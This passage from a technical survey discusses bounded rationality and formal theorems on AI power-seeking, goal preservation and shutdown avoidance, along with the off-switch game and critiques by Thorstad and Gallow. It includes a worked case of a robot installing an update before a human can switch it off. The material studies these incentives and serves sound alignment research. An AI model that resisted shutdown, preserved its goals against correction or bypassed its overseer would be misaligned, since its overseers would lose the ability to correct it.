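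Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that their algorithm makes no decisions, not even about what to think about. An agent could try to use the algorithm's probabilities to maximise expected utility, but it would again need to know what would happen if it took an action it is nearly certain it won't take.

### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar test directly to choices. In one example, an agent chooses between 0.6 for certain and the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Bayesian decision theory implies that the agent should calculate the digit and then choose. If nobody can calculate it, or predict it better than chance, the sensible choice is 0.6.

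In another of their examples, omniscience is impossible even in principle. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A, and 0 if it chooses B. A logically omniscient agent that never randomises would know its choice in advance. If it knew it would choose A, B would be worth more, so it would choose B. If it knew it would choose B, A would be worth more, so it would choose A. Such an agent therefore cannot choose the option it knows to be best.

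#### The two requirements

Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two requirements:

- **No overestimation:** in the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
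- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly faces the choice between A and B. One hypothesis always recommends A and predicts a reward of 0.5. This prediction is right every time the agent tests it, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least 0.5, and because the agent is not allowed to overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 0.5. B gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must choose A almost every time.

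The agent never has to work out what reward B would have given. This avoids a problem with regret, which compares an agent's reward with what another action would have earned. An agent that always takes A gets 0.5 when B would have given 1, and an agent that always takes B gets 0 when A would have given 0.5. Both have a regret of 0.5 per decision, however long they learn. Hidden randomisation could reduce the regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues reject a requirement to randomise, partly because reducing regret can also reduce the rewards an agent receives.

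#### An auction among hypotheses

A program can meet both requirements by holding an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows that bidder's recommendation, and the bidder receives the resulting reward.

Suppose a hypothesis recommends betting on distant binary digits of π and predicts a reward of 0.9. The bets pay 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis loses about 0.4 each time it wins the auction and soon runs out of wealth. The program gives every hypothesis a small allowance so that it can occasionally bid again and be tested. The total allowance per decision falls towards zero, so these tests take up a shrinking share of the agent's decisions.

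#### What the theory recommends

In repeated versions of Newcomb's problem, these agents learn to take one box, because agents that do so receive more. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. They can also settle on many other outcomes, so the theory does not predict cooperation.

The theory is easier to apply than bounded optimality because Oesterheld and colleagues give a general method for building the agent. But it guarantees good behaviour only in the long run and does not guide an agent that faces a single, unfamiliar decision. It also leaves out the effect of today's choice on later decisions. Finally, the agent normally cannot be one of its own hypotheses. If the hypotheses include everything a program can compute within a certain time, the agent itself needs more time than that.

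### Trusting a more capable successor

A sophisticated chooser plans around what its later self will do, but it cannot do this in detail if its later self will know more or reason better. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city and trusts her later self to work out the details. Vingean reflection is the problem of how an agent can justifiably trust a more capable successor to pursue its goals when it cannot predict what the successor will do.

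The problem disappears if the agent is logically omniscient, because knowing that its successor will act optimally would then be the same as knowing each of its successor's actions, except when several actions are tied for best.

Updateless decision theory recommends that an agent choose a policy covering every situation its successor could face. An agent with limited reasoning would then have to solve a larger problem than its more capable successor, which would only have to choose an action, because there are usually far more policies than actions. With two actions and ten possible observations, there are 2^10 = 1,024 policies.

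#### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action only when it can prove the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that uses the same logic and follows the same rule, but can find longer proofs. To approve the design, the agent needs to know that any action its successor proves safe is actually safe.

For each action, this has the form "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove such a statement in its logic only if it can already prove P. The agent would therefore have to find every proof itself, which would make the successor useless.

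An agent can't assume that everything its own logic proves is true. If it did, it would be assuming that if its logic proves 1 = 2, then 1 = 2, and by Löb's theorem its logic would then prove 1 = 2. It could safely trust a successor that uses a weaker logic, but each generation would then need a weaker logic than the one before.

Trust without a good reason causes a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once and does not care when. If it trusts its later self to press the button, it has no need to press it today. Each later self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant report that existing solutions cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers.

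Logical induction offers another basis for trust, because a logical inductor can learn that a system of logic is reliable without proving it. It comes to expect that no proof of any computable length will derive a contradiction from its own axioms, and it can learn the same about stronger axioms. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, since the inductor never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent. But the inductor is guaranteed to trust later beliefs only when the same algorithm produces them. An agent would have to learn from experience whether to trust a successor with a different design, and it would still need some way to judge the successor's choices.

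### The Heating Up game

Thinking takes time and can also have side effects, as in the earlier example, which *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) calls the Heating Up game. The agent can easily take one prize from a box, or do a long calculation to get all ten, but the box destroys its prizes if the agent's computer gives off too much heat.

| Action | Reward if the computer stays cool | Reward if it overheats |
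|---|---|---|
| Take one prize | 1 | 0 |
| Open the box | 10 | 0 |

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take in actions and return observations and rewards. In a game Soares considers, two agents could both choose to open a box, but one might get 10 while the other gets 0 because its calculation produced more heat. Their actions don't explain the difference, so Soares concludes that this framework cannot represent the game.

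Wyeth replies that an AIXI-like agent could learn about the heat if it controlled its own computations. This treats a long calculation as an action and heat as one of its effects, so the answer depends on what the modeller counts as an action. A time-limited version of AIXI that runs the same exhaustive search at every step would still have no way to let its computer cool down.

Bounded optimality also leaves out some physical effects of running a program. Russell and Subramanian account for the time a program takes, because the environment can change while the agent is thinking. But in their definitions a program affects the environment only through its actions, so two programs that take the same actions at the same times have the same value, even if one overheats the computer. A designer could include this effect by counting heat as one of the program's outputs.

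Soares also shows that limiting AIXI's computing time does not make it an embedded agent. If a predictor considers only environments that a program can simulate in at most t steps per turn, it needs more than t steps per turn to check them all, so it assigns probability zero to its own existence.

Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain bounded rationality directly. AIXI has no use for a calculator or written notes, so studying it reveals little about when an agent should use them. Wyeth thinks a complete theory would have to identify something like the best program for any given machine, which would mean solving most of artificial intelligence. Of the existing approaches, Wyeth finds infra-Bayesianism increasingly promising, because its researchers look for algorithms with provable guarantees. But a guarantee for one algorithm may reveal little about a more advanced agent that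 has found a better one.

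## How the assumptions affect predictions of power-seeking and shutdown avoidance

Omohundro's claim that capable systems would try to preserve their goals is an instance of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping one's final goals unchanged, help with almost any final goal. Bostrom inferred that intelligent agents with very different final goals would probably pursue these intermediate goals, and he saw this as a reason to fear that building a superintelligent machine would lead to catastrophe by default.

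Several researchers have since tried to prove versions of this idea. Their proofs need few assumptions about the agent's final goal, but they do rely on assumptions about what the agent knows. An agent gains from keeping its options open only if it can use them well, which requires knowledge of its environment and of its own later choices.

### Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues measure how much power an agent has in a state s by averaging over possible reward functions R:

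POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

Here V(s) is the highest expected return from s under R, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ) / γ converts the discounted total into an average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, where the reward averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so this agent's POWER is 2/3.

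The second figure assumes that the agent knows how to reach both states and will go to the better one. Turner and colleagues drop this assumption in an appendix, remarking that you would buy the winning lottery ticket under some policy, but you hardly have the power to win the lottery. They describe an environment with an astronomical number of actions. If the agent goes left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. If it goes right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions.

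| First move | POWER if the agent knows every action | POWER if it doesn't know the two rare actions |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Right | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The fully informed agent gains power by going right, and the other gains power by going left.

### The symmetry argument

Turner and colleagues show that most reward functions favour staying in operation by counting reward functions in groups. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a later paper by Turner and Tadepalli, illustrates the method with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end with the player dead, holding a cherry or holding an apple, and these endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, and survival is better in the other four.

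The general proof starts with any reward function that makes shutdown the best final state and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other final state. The new reward function favours staying on. Different original functions produce different new ones, so among the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour staying on as favour shutdown.

The argument relies on the agent's knowledge to get from "this final state has the highest reward" to "the agent goes there". The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. If the discount factor γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, so having more options later doesn't affect its choice.

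Even a well-informed optimal agent doesn't always move towards states with more POWER. In another example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the first is a detour for those functions.

Turner and colleagues also note that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see the current state. In most real tasks the agent sees only part of the state, and trained systems are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but say they have not proved that a superintelligent system would seek power. They also do not know when an agent that seeks POWER would take it from others. Finally, they give every rearranged reward function equal weight in their count, although designers try to choose good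 ones.

### An agent with random desires

Gallow tests instrumental convergence on Sia, the paperclip collector from Pay for Ignorance, but now samples her desires at random from all possible desires. No outcome is more desirable than another on average, each outcome's value is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and the values are independent of one another. Sia knows her own desires, though the theorist does not, and she assigns a probability to each outcome of each act.

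In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. A bias can therefore arise only when Sia chooses among at least three acts or makes a series of choices.

#### Acts that leave less to chance

Suppose the values of outcomes follow the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. From the theorist's point of view, the expected utility that Sia will assign to an act A has standard deviation

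σ × √( Σ P(W | A)² )

where P(W | A) is her probability for outcome W if she performs A. The square root is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. Averaging over several outcomes pulls an act's expected utility towards the middle, so the act is less likely to be the best of three or more. It is also less likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

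How much an act leaves to chance depends on what Sia knows. Gallow points out that Sia could not foresee what she would choose after making herself more intelligent, so her bias against leaving things to chance counts against self-improvement. It may even count against survival if her continued existence makes the future harder to predict.

#### Small worlds and grand worlds

The result also depends on what counts as an outcome. Gallow adapts Savage's term and calls a decision "small world" if the same outcome could follow from two different acts. In a "grand world" decision, each outcome's description includes which act Sia chose.

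Suppose Sia has, for every outcome, an act that is certain to produce it, and also one act whose outcome is uncertain. In a small world, the uncertain act can never be better than all the others, because its expected value is an average of the outcomes' values and can't exceed the largest of them. In a grand world it can, since Sia might enjoy not knowing what will happen. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision, every act is the single best choice for infinitely many possible desires.

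Gallow considers grand worlds the right setting for predicting real behaviour. If Sia wants to calculate digits of π, a model should allow that she might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to seize resources. Turner and colleagues assign rewards to states regardless of how the agent reaches them, which rules out many such preferences.

#### Preserving desires

Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b, and can first adopt new desires that would make her choose a. In a small world, her present desires are equally likely to favour a or b. She keeps them if they favour b, and doesn't mind whether she changes them if they favour a.

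In a grand world, Sia might also care about changing her desires in itself. She then compares the value of changing her desires and getting a with the higher of two values, that of keeping them and getting a and that of keeping them and getting b. If all three values come independently from the same continuous distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. This result agrees in direction with the self-modification theorems and requires similar knowledge, since Sia has to know what she would choose with each set of desires.

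#### Take or Wait, and Russian roulette

In a game Gallow calls Take or Wait, Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, only one of her ten plans takes the first prize, so a resolute Sia probably waits. A sophisticated Sia probably waits too, because she compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. Both are biased towards acts that lead to more choices.

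This is different from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, for up to five rounds. She has six possible plans, and five of them begin with playing. Gallow imagines a resolute Sia who is equally likely to adopt any plan, and who therefore plays the first round with probability 5/6, although playing all five would kill her about 60% of the time. A sophisticated Sia is more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option, but she is still biased towards playing.

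Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the three biases that do exist give Bostrom's fear weak support at best. A bias towards an act makes it more likely, but not necessarily likely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion favour round numbers, but few will say exactly 500,000,000.

### The premise about later choices

Tarsney defends more of the original idea. In this model, an agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose the first position. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position.

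Tarsney applies this to survival. By doing nothing, a living agent can usually get the same lottery as if it were dead, so survival only adds to the lotteries it can choose from. Free information also adds to them, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Roulette is not a counterexample, because neither playing nor taking the safe option offers everything that the other does.

The proofs assume, as backward induction does, that the agents are "certain that their utilities will not change over time" and that they will go on maximising expected utility. Without this assumption, a wider range of options can be worth less to an agent, because its later self may pick something it now dislikes. Pay for Ignorance shows that free information can also harm an agent when a predictor is involved.

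Even with the premise, many positions cannot be ranked. For example, suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and make the other nine equally likely. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

| Agent's utilities | Value of ruling one out | Value of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
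| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what both kinds of agent will prefer. The prediction of power-seeking is strongest for an agent within reach of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser of the kind Tarsney describes would prefer any other position, though the sacrifices or risks involved in getting there might deter it.

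### How much self-trust an option requires

Tarsney leaves open how much more likely an agent is to choose the more powerful position, and suggests independent, uniform utilities as one assumption for calculating it. The illustrative calculation below uses that assumption and is not a result from any of these papers.

An agent can accept a fixed outcome now or wait and choose later among n other outcomes. All the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent knows them. It expects to pick the best of the n with probability p, and otherwise to pick at random. Waiting is therefore worth

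p × (utility of the best) + (1 − p) × (average utility)

The best of n uniform utilities averages n/(n + 1), and their average is 1/2 in expectation. The fixed outcome is worth less than any given number v between 0 and 1 with probability v, so the probability that the agent waits equals the expected value of waiting:

P(wait) = p × n/(n + 1) + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p(n − 1) / (2(n + 1))

| Number of later options | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 |
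|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.745 | 0.5 |

The left-hand column includes two of Gallow's cases, the choice about keeping desires (n = 2) and Take or Wait with ten prizes (n = 9). An agent that trusts itself fully almost always waits if it will have enough options. An agent with p = 0.5 waits at most 75% of the time, however many options it has.

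Goals that change can reverse the agent's preference for waiting. If the agent expects its later self to pick whichever option it now considers worst, waiting for nine options is worth 0.1 on average, so it waits only 10% of the time.

#### Ignorance of the environment has the same effect

Now suppose the agent is sure it will choose well, but is unsure which act produces which outcome. Each of n levers has a label naming its outcome. The labels are correct with probability p and randomly shuffled otherwise. The agent will pull the lever labelled with its favourite outcome. It gets that outcome if the labels are correct and a random one if they aren't, so the value and probability of waiting are the same as before.

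The agent can also have both kinds of ignorance at once. If it trusts itself with probability 0.7 and the labels with an independent probability of 0.7, it assigns probability 0.49 to getting its favourite for a good reason. With nine options, it waits about 70% of the time.

An agent that knows how to reach only some of the outcomes, and can reliably choose among those, behaves as if the others did not exist. If it knows how to reach three of the nine, it waits 75% of the time.

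#### Belief and ability

The number p describes what the agent believes about itself. With nine options, a naive chooser that expects to choose well but then chooses at random still waits 90% of the time and averages a utility of 0.55. An agent that correctly expects to choose at random waits half the time and averages 0.63. One that chooses well and knows it averages 0.91. An observer who sees an agent keep its options open therefore learns that the agent trusts its later choices, but not whether that trust is justified.

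Examining options can also take effort, which is one reason Gallow gives for preferring fewer of them. Going from nine options to ten raises the expected utility of the best option from 0.9 to about 0.909. If the agent has to examine every option, and examining each one takes effort equivalent to 0.01 units of utility, it would be better off without the tenth.

### Dropping optimality

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimal choice with a weaker condition, retargetability. Suppose a decision procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. It is retargetable from A to B if some fixed rearrangement of the setting changes every choice of A into a choice of B. If n rearrangements do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then among all the rearranged versions of any setting, at least n times as many lead to B as to A.

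Retargetability applies to much more than optimal agents. An agent that always picks the worst outcome is retargetable, because swapping two utilities also changes which outcome is worst. So is any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of outcomes. A procedure that does the same thing whatever its setting may not be retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli even include a procedure that picks its final outcome at random, which ends up in the larger set more often because that set contains more outcomes. The procedure selects from all the possible outcomes, with the way to reach the selected one already known. They compare this to driving to a random place, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. This is why the result differs from the last column of the table above, where a random chooser has no preference for keeping options open.

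An agent's knowledge of its environment still matters when the agent is not assumed to be optimal. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player starts in one room and must explore many others to collect keys and swords. DQN, an early deep-learning program, never learned to leave the first room. Rewarding it for objects in other rooms did not change its behaviour, because it never found those objects. A program that can explore further is retargetable, since a high enough reward for swords will lead it to leave the room and find one. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable for this reason.

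Retargetability over immediate actions can make death more likely than survival. Suppose the player has five actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. A procedure that ranks actions by immediate reward usually picks one of the other four, and the player dies. A procedure that ranks final outcomes, and correctly models the ladder as leading to most of them, usually picks the ladder.

### Goals learned in training

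A randomly chosen reward function is a poor guide to a trained system, because training makes some goals more likely than others. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that would have produced the same behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent whose goal was to get the coin would have behaved the same as one whose goal was to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, trained agents ignored it.

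Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, from which it can shut down or go on to other states that it never visited in training. Rearranging the rewards of these states doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training data, so the swapping argument still works. If the agent could reach and keep revisiting any of n states, and gives enough weight to future rewards, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals make it avoid shutdown, or 90% when n = 9.

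The theorem assumes the agent knows more than its training provides. The agent acts optimally in future states, none of which it has seen, so it must know where each action leads. An agent that had learned only from the states it had visited would be in the same position as the lever-puller with unreliable labels.

The result also depends on how the model treats shutdown. Turner and colleagues let the agent collect the shutdown state's reward at every later step, while Krakovna and Kramar let it collect that reward once. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is a state where the agent can stay forever, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A reward of r per step in that state is worth 10r in total. If the two states' rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown is the better choice 50% of the time when its reward is collected at every step, but only 5% of the time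 when it is collected once.

Krakovna and Kramar also describe their other assumptions as simplifications. They assume that the agent has learned a goal, that it was equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training, and that no reward is negative.

### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts the mathematics but doubts that it supports fears of catastrophe. He argues that the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which are much less extreme than permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank for it, because they care about other things as well.

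Thorstad also describes a "wise fool" problem in arguments for catastrophe. They assume that an agent can reason and plan well enough to defeat humanity, but rely on simple reinforcement learning models in which it has little ability to recognise reasons against doing so. This is a fair criticism of the range of goals in the models. More knowledge alone would not ensure that the agent acts on those reasons, though, since, as Thorstad acknowledges, an agent can understand a moral reason without giving it any weight.

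#### Dreamland

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) criticises the counting method with an example in which a designer replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states where the agent could settle and the rest of the world has nine, then under independent random rewards the best destination is in Dreamland 91% of the time.

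Defenders of the theorems might accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers would have an easy way to make them harmless. Or they might reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the 90 states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but points out that it gives up the rule that an agent has more reasons to go where there are more states. The same doubt then applies to the states an agent could reach by avoiding shutdown, because how many of them count as different depends on what the agent cares about, and the theorist is assumed not to know that.

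#### Rearranged values

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on its own values, even if most rearrangements of them would favour something else. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who would rob her, but this doesn't show that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding more crimes to the list produces many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make the person more dangerous.

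Krakovna and Kramar answer part of this objection by excluding goals that don't fit the training data, but they still assume that training selects at random from the remaining goals. Thorstad expects a system that can learn about morality to generalise better than this assumption implies, even from imperfect training. Their disagreement can't be resolved by theorems about optimal choice, because it is about which goals training produces.

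### Turner's later doubts

Turner has also come to doubt the value of reasoning from optimal policies. In an online debate about the original theorems, Turner defended them as a useful simplification, like a physicist treating a cow as a sphere. One critic replied that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power, so studying it reveals little about agents that are merely very capable. Turner later agreed and called ignoring this point a serious error.

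Turner also argued in that debate that an agent doesn't need to find the optimal policy to avoid shutdown, because it only has to find one policy that it considers better than shutting down. This argument still has some force, and it requires the agent to know much less than the theorems assume. But the agent must know of such a policy and expect to carry it out, as the option-value calculation shows.

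Turner's other doubt concerns reward. Turner and Tadepalli explain that reward in training changes how a neural network behaves, but the trained network need not be trying to obtain reward. Turner now thinks the theorems are more informative about agents that plan with their own utility functions than about optimal policies for a reward function.

### The off-switch game

In all these theorems, the agent knows its own reward function. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) drops this assumption. A robot's objective is to maximise its human user's utility, but it is uncertain what the user's preferences are. It can take an action with an unknown utility U to the human, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

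If the human knows U and chooses correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting is then worth

E[ max(U, 0) ]

Waiting for the human's decision is never worth less to the robot than acting at once, which is worth E[U], or switching itself off, which is worth 0. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that U = 10 and a 30% chance that U = −10. Acting at once is worth 4. Waiting is worth 7, because the human would switch the robot off if U = −10, so the robot does not disable its off switch.

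Waiting keeps an option open, but the human will use it, so her mistakes matter in the same way as the agent's distrust of itself did earlier. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, and the robot should wait only if e is below 30%. If the robot were 95% sure that U = 10, it should wait only if e were below 5%. In this example, the robot defers exactly when the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, even if the human never errs.

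*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that a programmer's error in the robot's model of possible reward functions can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the robot's prior excludes the true reward function, the robot can become confident of a false one, as in the fair coin example, and stop treating the command as useful information.

#### When the human can't see everything

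In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Andrew Garber and colleagues, gives the robot and the human different information. In this version, a robot may avoid shutdown even if it shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational.

For example, suppose a robot can install a software update. Only the robot can see whether the update is compatible with the computer, and only the human knows whether she needs her old files today. Each has a 50% chance of being true, independent of the other, and the robot and the human cannot communicate. The table gives the utility of installing the update.

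| | Human doesn't need the files | Human needs the files |
|---|---|---|
| Update is compatible | 10 | 2 |
| Update is incompatible | 6 | −10 |

If the robot always waits, a human who needs her files faces an average utility of −4 and switches it off. When the update is compatible, waiting is therefore worth 5 to the robot and installing at once is worth 6, so it installs before she can switch it off. When the update is incompatible, installing is worth −2 and waiting is worth 3, so it waits. The human can now infer from its waiting that the update is incompatible, and her decisions stay the same.

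This arrangement averages 4.5, compared with 4 if the robot always waits, so the human does better on average with a robot that sometimes bypasses her. If the robot could tell her what it sees, she would allow every compatible update, and it would lose nothing by waiting. But Garber and colleagues also show that limited communication can make a robot defer less often than it would with none.

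## What capable trained agents know about their environment and themselves

Predictions of shutdown avoidance apply most clearly to agents that know where their actions lead and trust their own later choices. Researchers have to use a trained system's behaviour to infer what it knows. They have proved that an agent needs knowledge of its environment to be competent in certain ways. The evidence about self-knowledge comes from experiments on language models.

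### From competence to a model of the environment

An agent can use a table of the best achievable returns, supplied by its designer, instead of a model of its environment, but the table works for only one reward function. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to pursue enough different goals must have learned how its environment works.

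The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. It takes a goal as input and never randomises.

A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

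#### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

An observer can work out the transition probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first action. For example, suppose the recycling robot can achieve its goal in two ways:

- wait now, and then have the battery survive at most r of its next ten searches on a low charge
- search now, and then have the battery survive more than r of them.

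The robot can't influence how many searches the battery survives, so it should choose whichever result is more likely. If β, the chance of surviving each search, is 0.5, the battery has a 38% chance of surviving at most four searches and a 62% chance of surviving at most five. An optimal robot therefore starts choosing to wait when r reaches 5. If β is 0.9, it starts doing so when r reaches 9.

An observer who sees the switch at 5 can infer that β is between about 0.45 and 0.55. With 100 searches and a switch at 50, the range narrows to between 0.495 and 0.505. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is less exact. Richens and colleagues prove that for a transition with true probability P, the error is at most

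√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| Failure rate δ | Largest error at depth 101 | Largest error at depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

These figures are for P = 0.5. An agent that maintains even a tenth of the best possible chance of success on very long goals must have learned an accurate model. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, which is larger than P itself, so the agent need not have learned whether the event is rare or impossible.

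#### Why short-sighted agents escape

Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve at the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If two actions reach the target with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, it takes the first, and it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. A longer goal can require it to choose between repeating one action many times and taking another course of action, and the right choice then depends on the size of the probability.

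Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training data could achieve deeper goals, and the environment models recovered from them were more accurate. The recovery worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition.

#### How far the result extends

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below 1/2. The method needs this limit because an agent that chose between the robot's two options by coin toss would have at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about β.

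Cifuentes also covers environments where the agent cannot see the current state, but the goals still refer to the hidden states, so an agent might achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. If the goals referred only to observations, a competent agent might not need to know the hidden transitions. The result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, because the proof relies on a policy of acting at random until the agent reaches the right state.

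These theorems support the assumption that a capable agent knows its environment's rules, but they do not cover permanent shutdown, because they assume that the agent can always return to its other states. They therefore do not show whether an agent that is competent at everything reversible has learned what happens when someone switches it off. Richens and colleagues add that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but that the agent may not use that information to plan.

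### Adapting to change requires causal knowledge

An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), concerns agents that pursue one goal in changing conditions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. She knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients, so she has to work out how it affects their diseases and symptoms. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments of the kind they study, an agent that makes good decisions after every change in a large class must have learned an approximate causal model. For small losses of utility, the error in this model grows in proportion to the loss.

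The method looks for the point where a change alters the agent's decision. Suppose an agent can bet on rain at even odds, and declines because the chance of rain is 20%. Someone then tells the agent that a machine will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is now q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches 50% when q = 0.375. An observer who sees the agent start to bet at that point can infer the original 20%.

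Other changes reveal what causes what. If someone sets a barometer by hand, an agent that still bets on rain according to its reading will lose money. To avoid this, the agent must know that barometers do not cause rain. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent pursuing many goals in an unchanging environment does not need to know this, because it can predict well from the correlation alone.

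Richens and Everitt's theorem applies only when the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as with a bet on the weather. This excludes ordinary Markov decision processes. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment.

### Can a language model predict its own answers?

These theorems assume that the agent will keep acting competently, but leave open whether it could predict this. None of them establishes that an agent has an accurate self-model.

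Experiments on self-knowledge in language models test several abilities, and a model could have any one of them without the others. One is predicting what it would do with a particular input. Another is describing its general dispositions, such as whether it gives in when users disagree. A third is privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack.

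In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions about their own hypothetical answers, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even. The models could not write out any reasoning first. Before special training, they did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on thousands of examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same examples.

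| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

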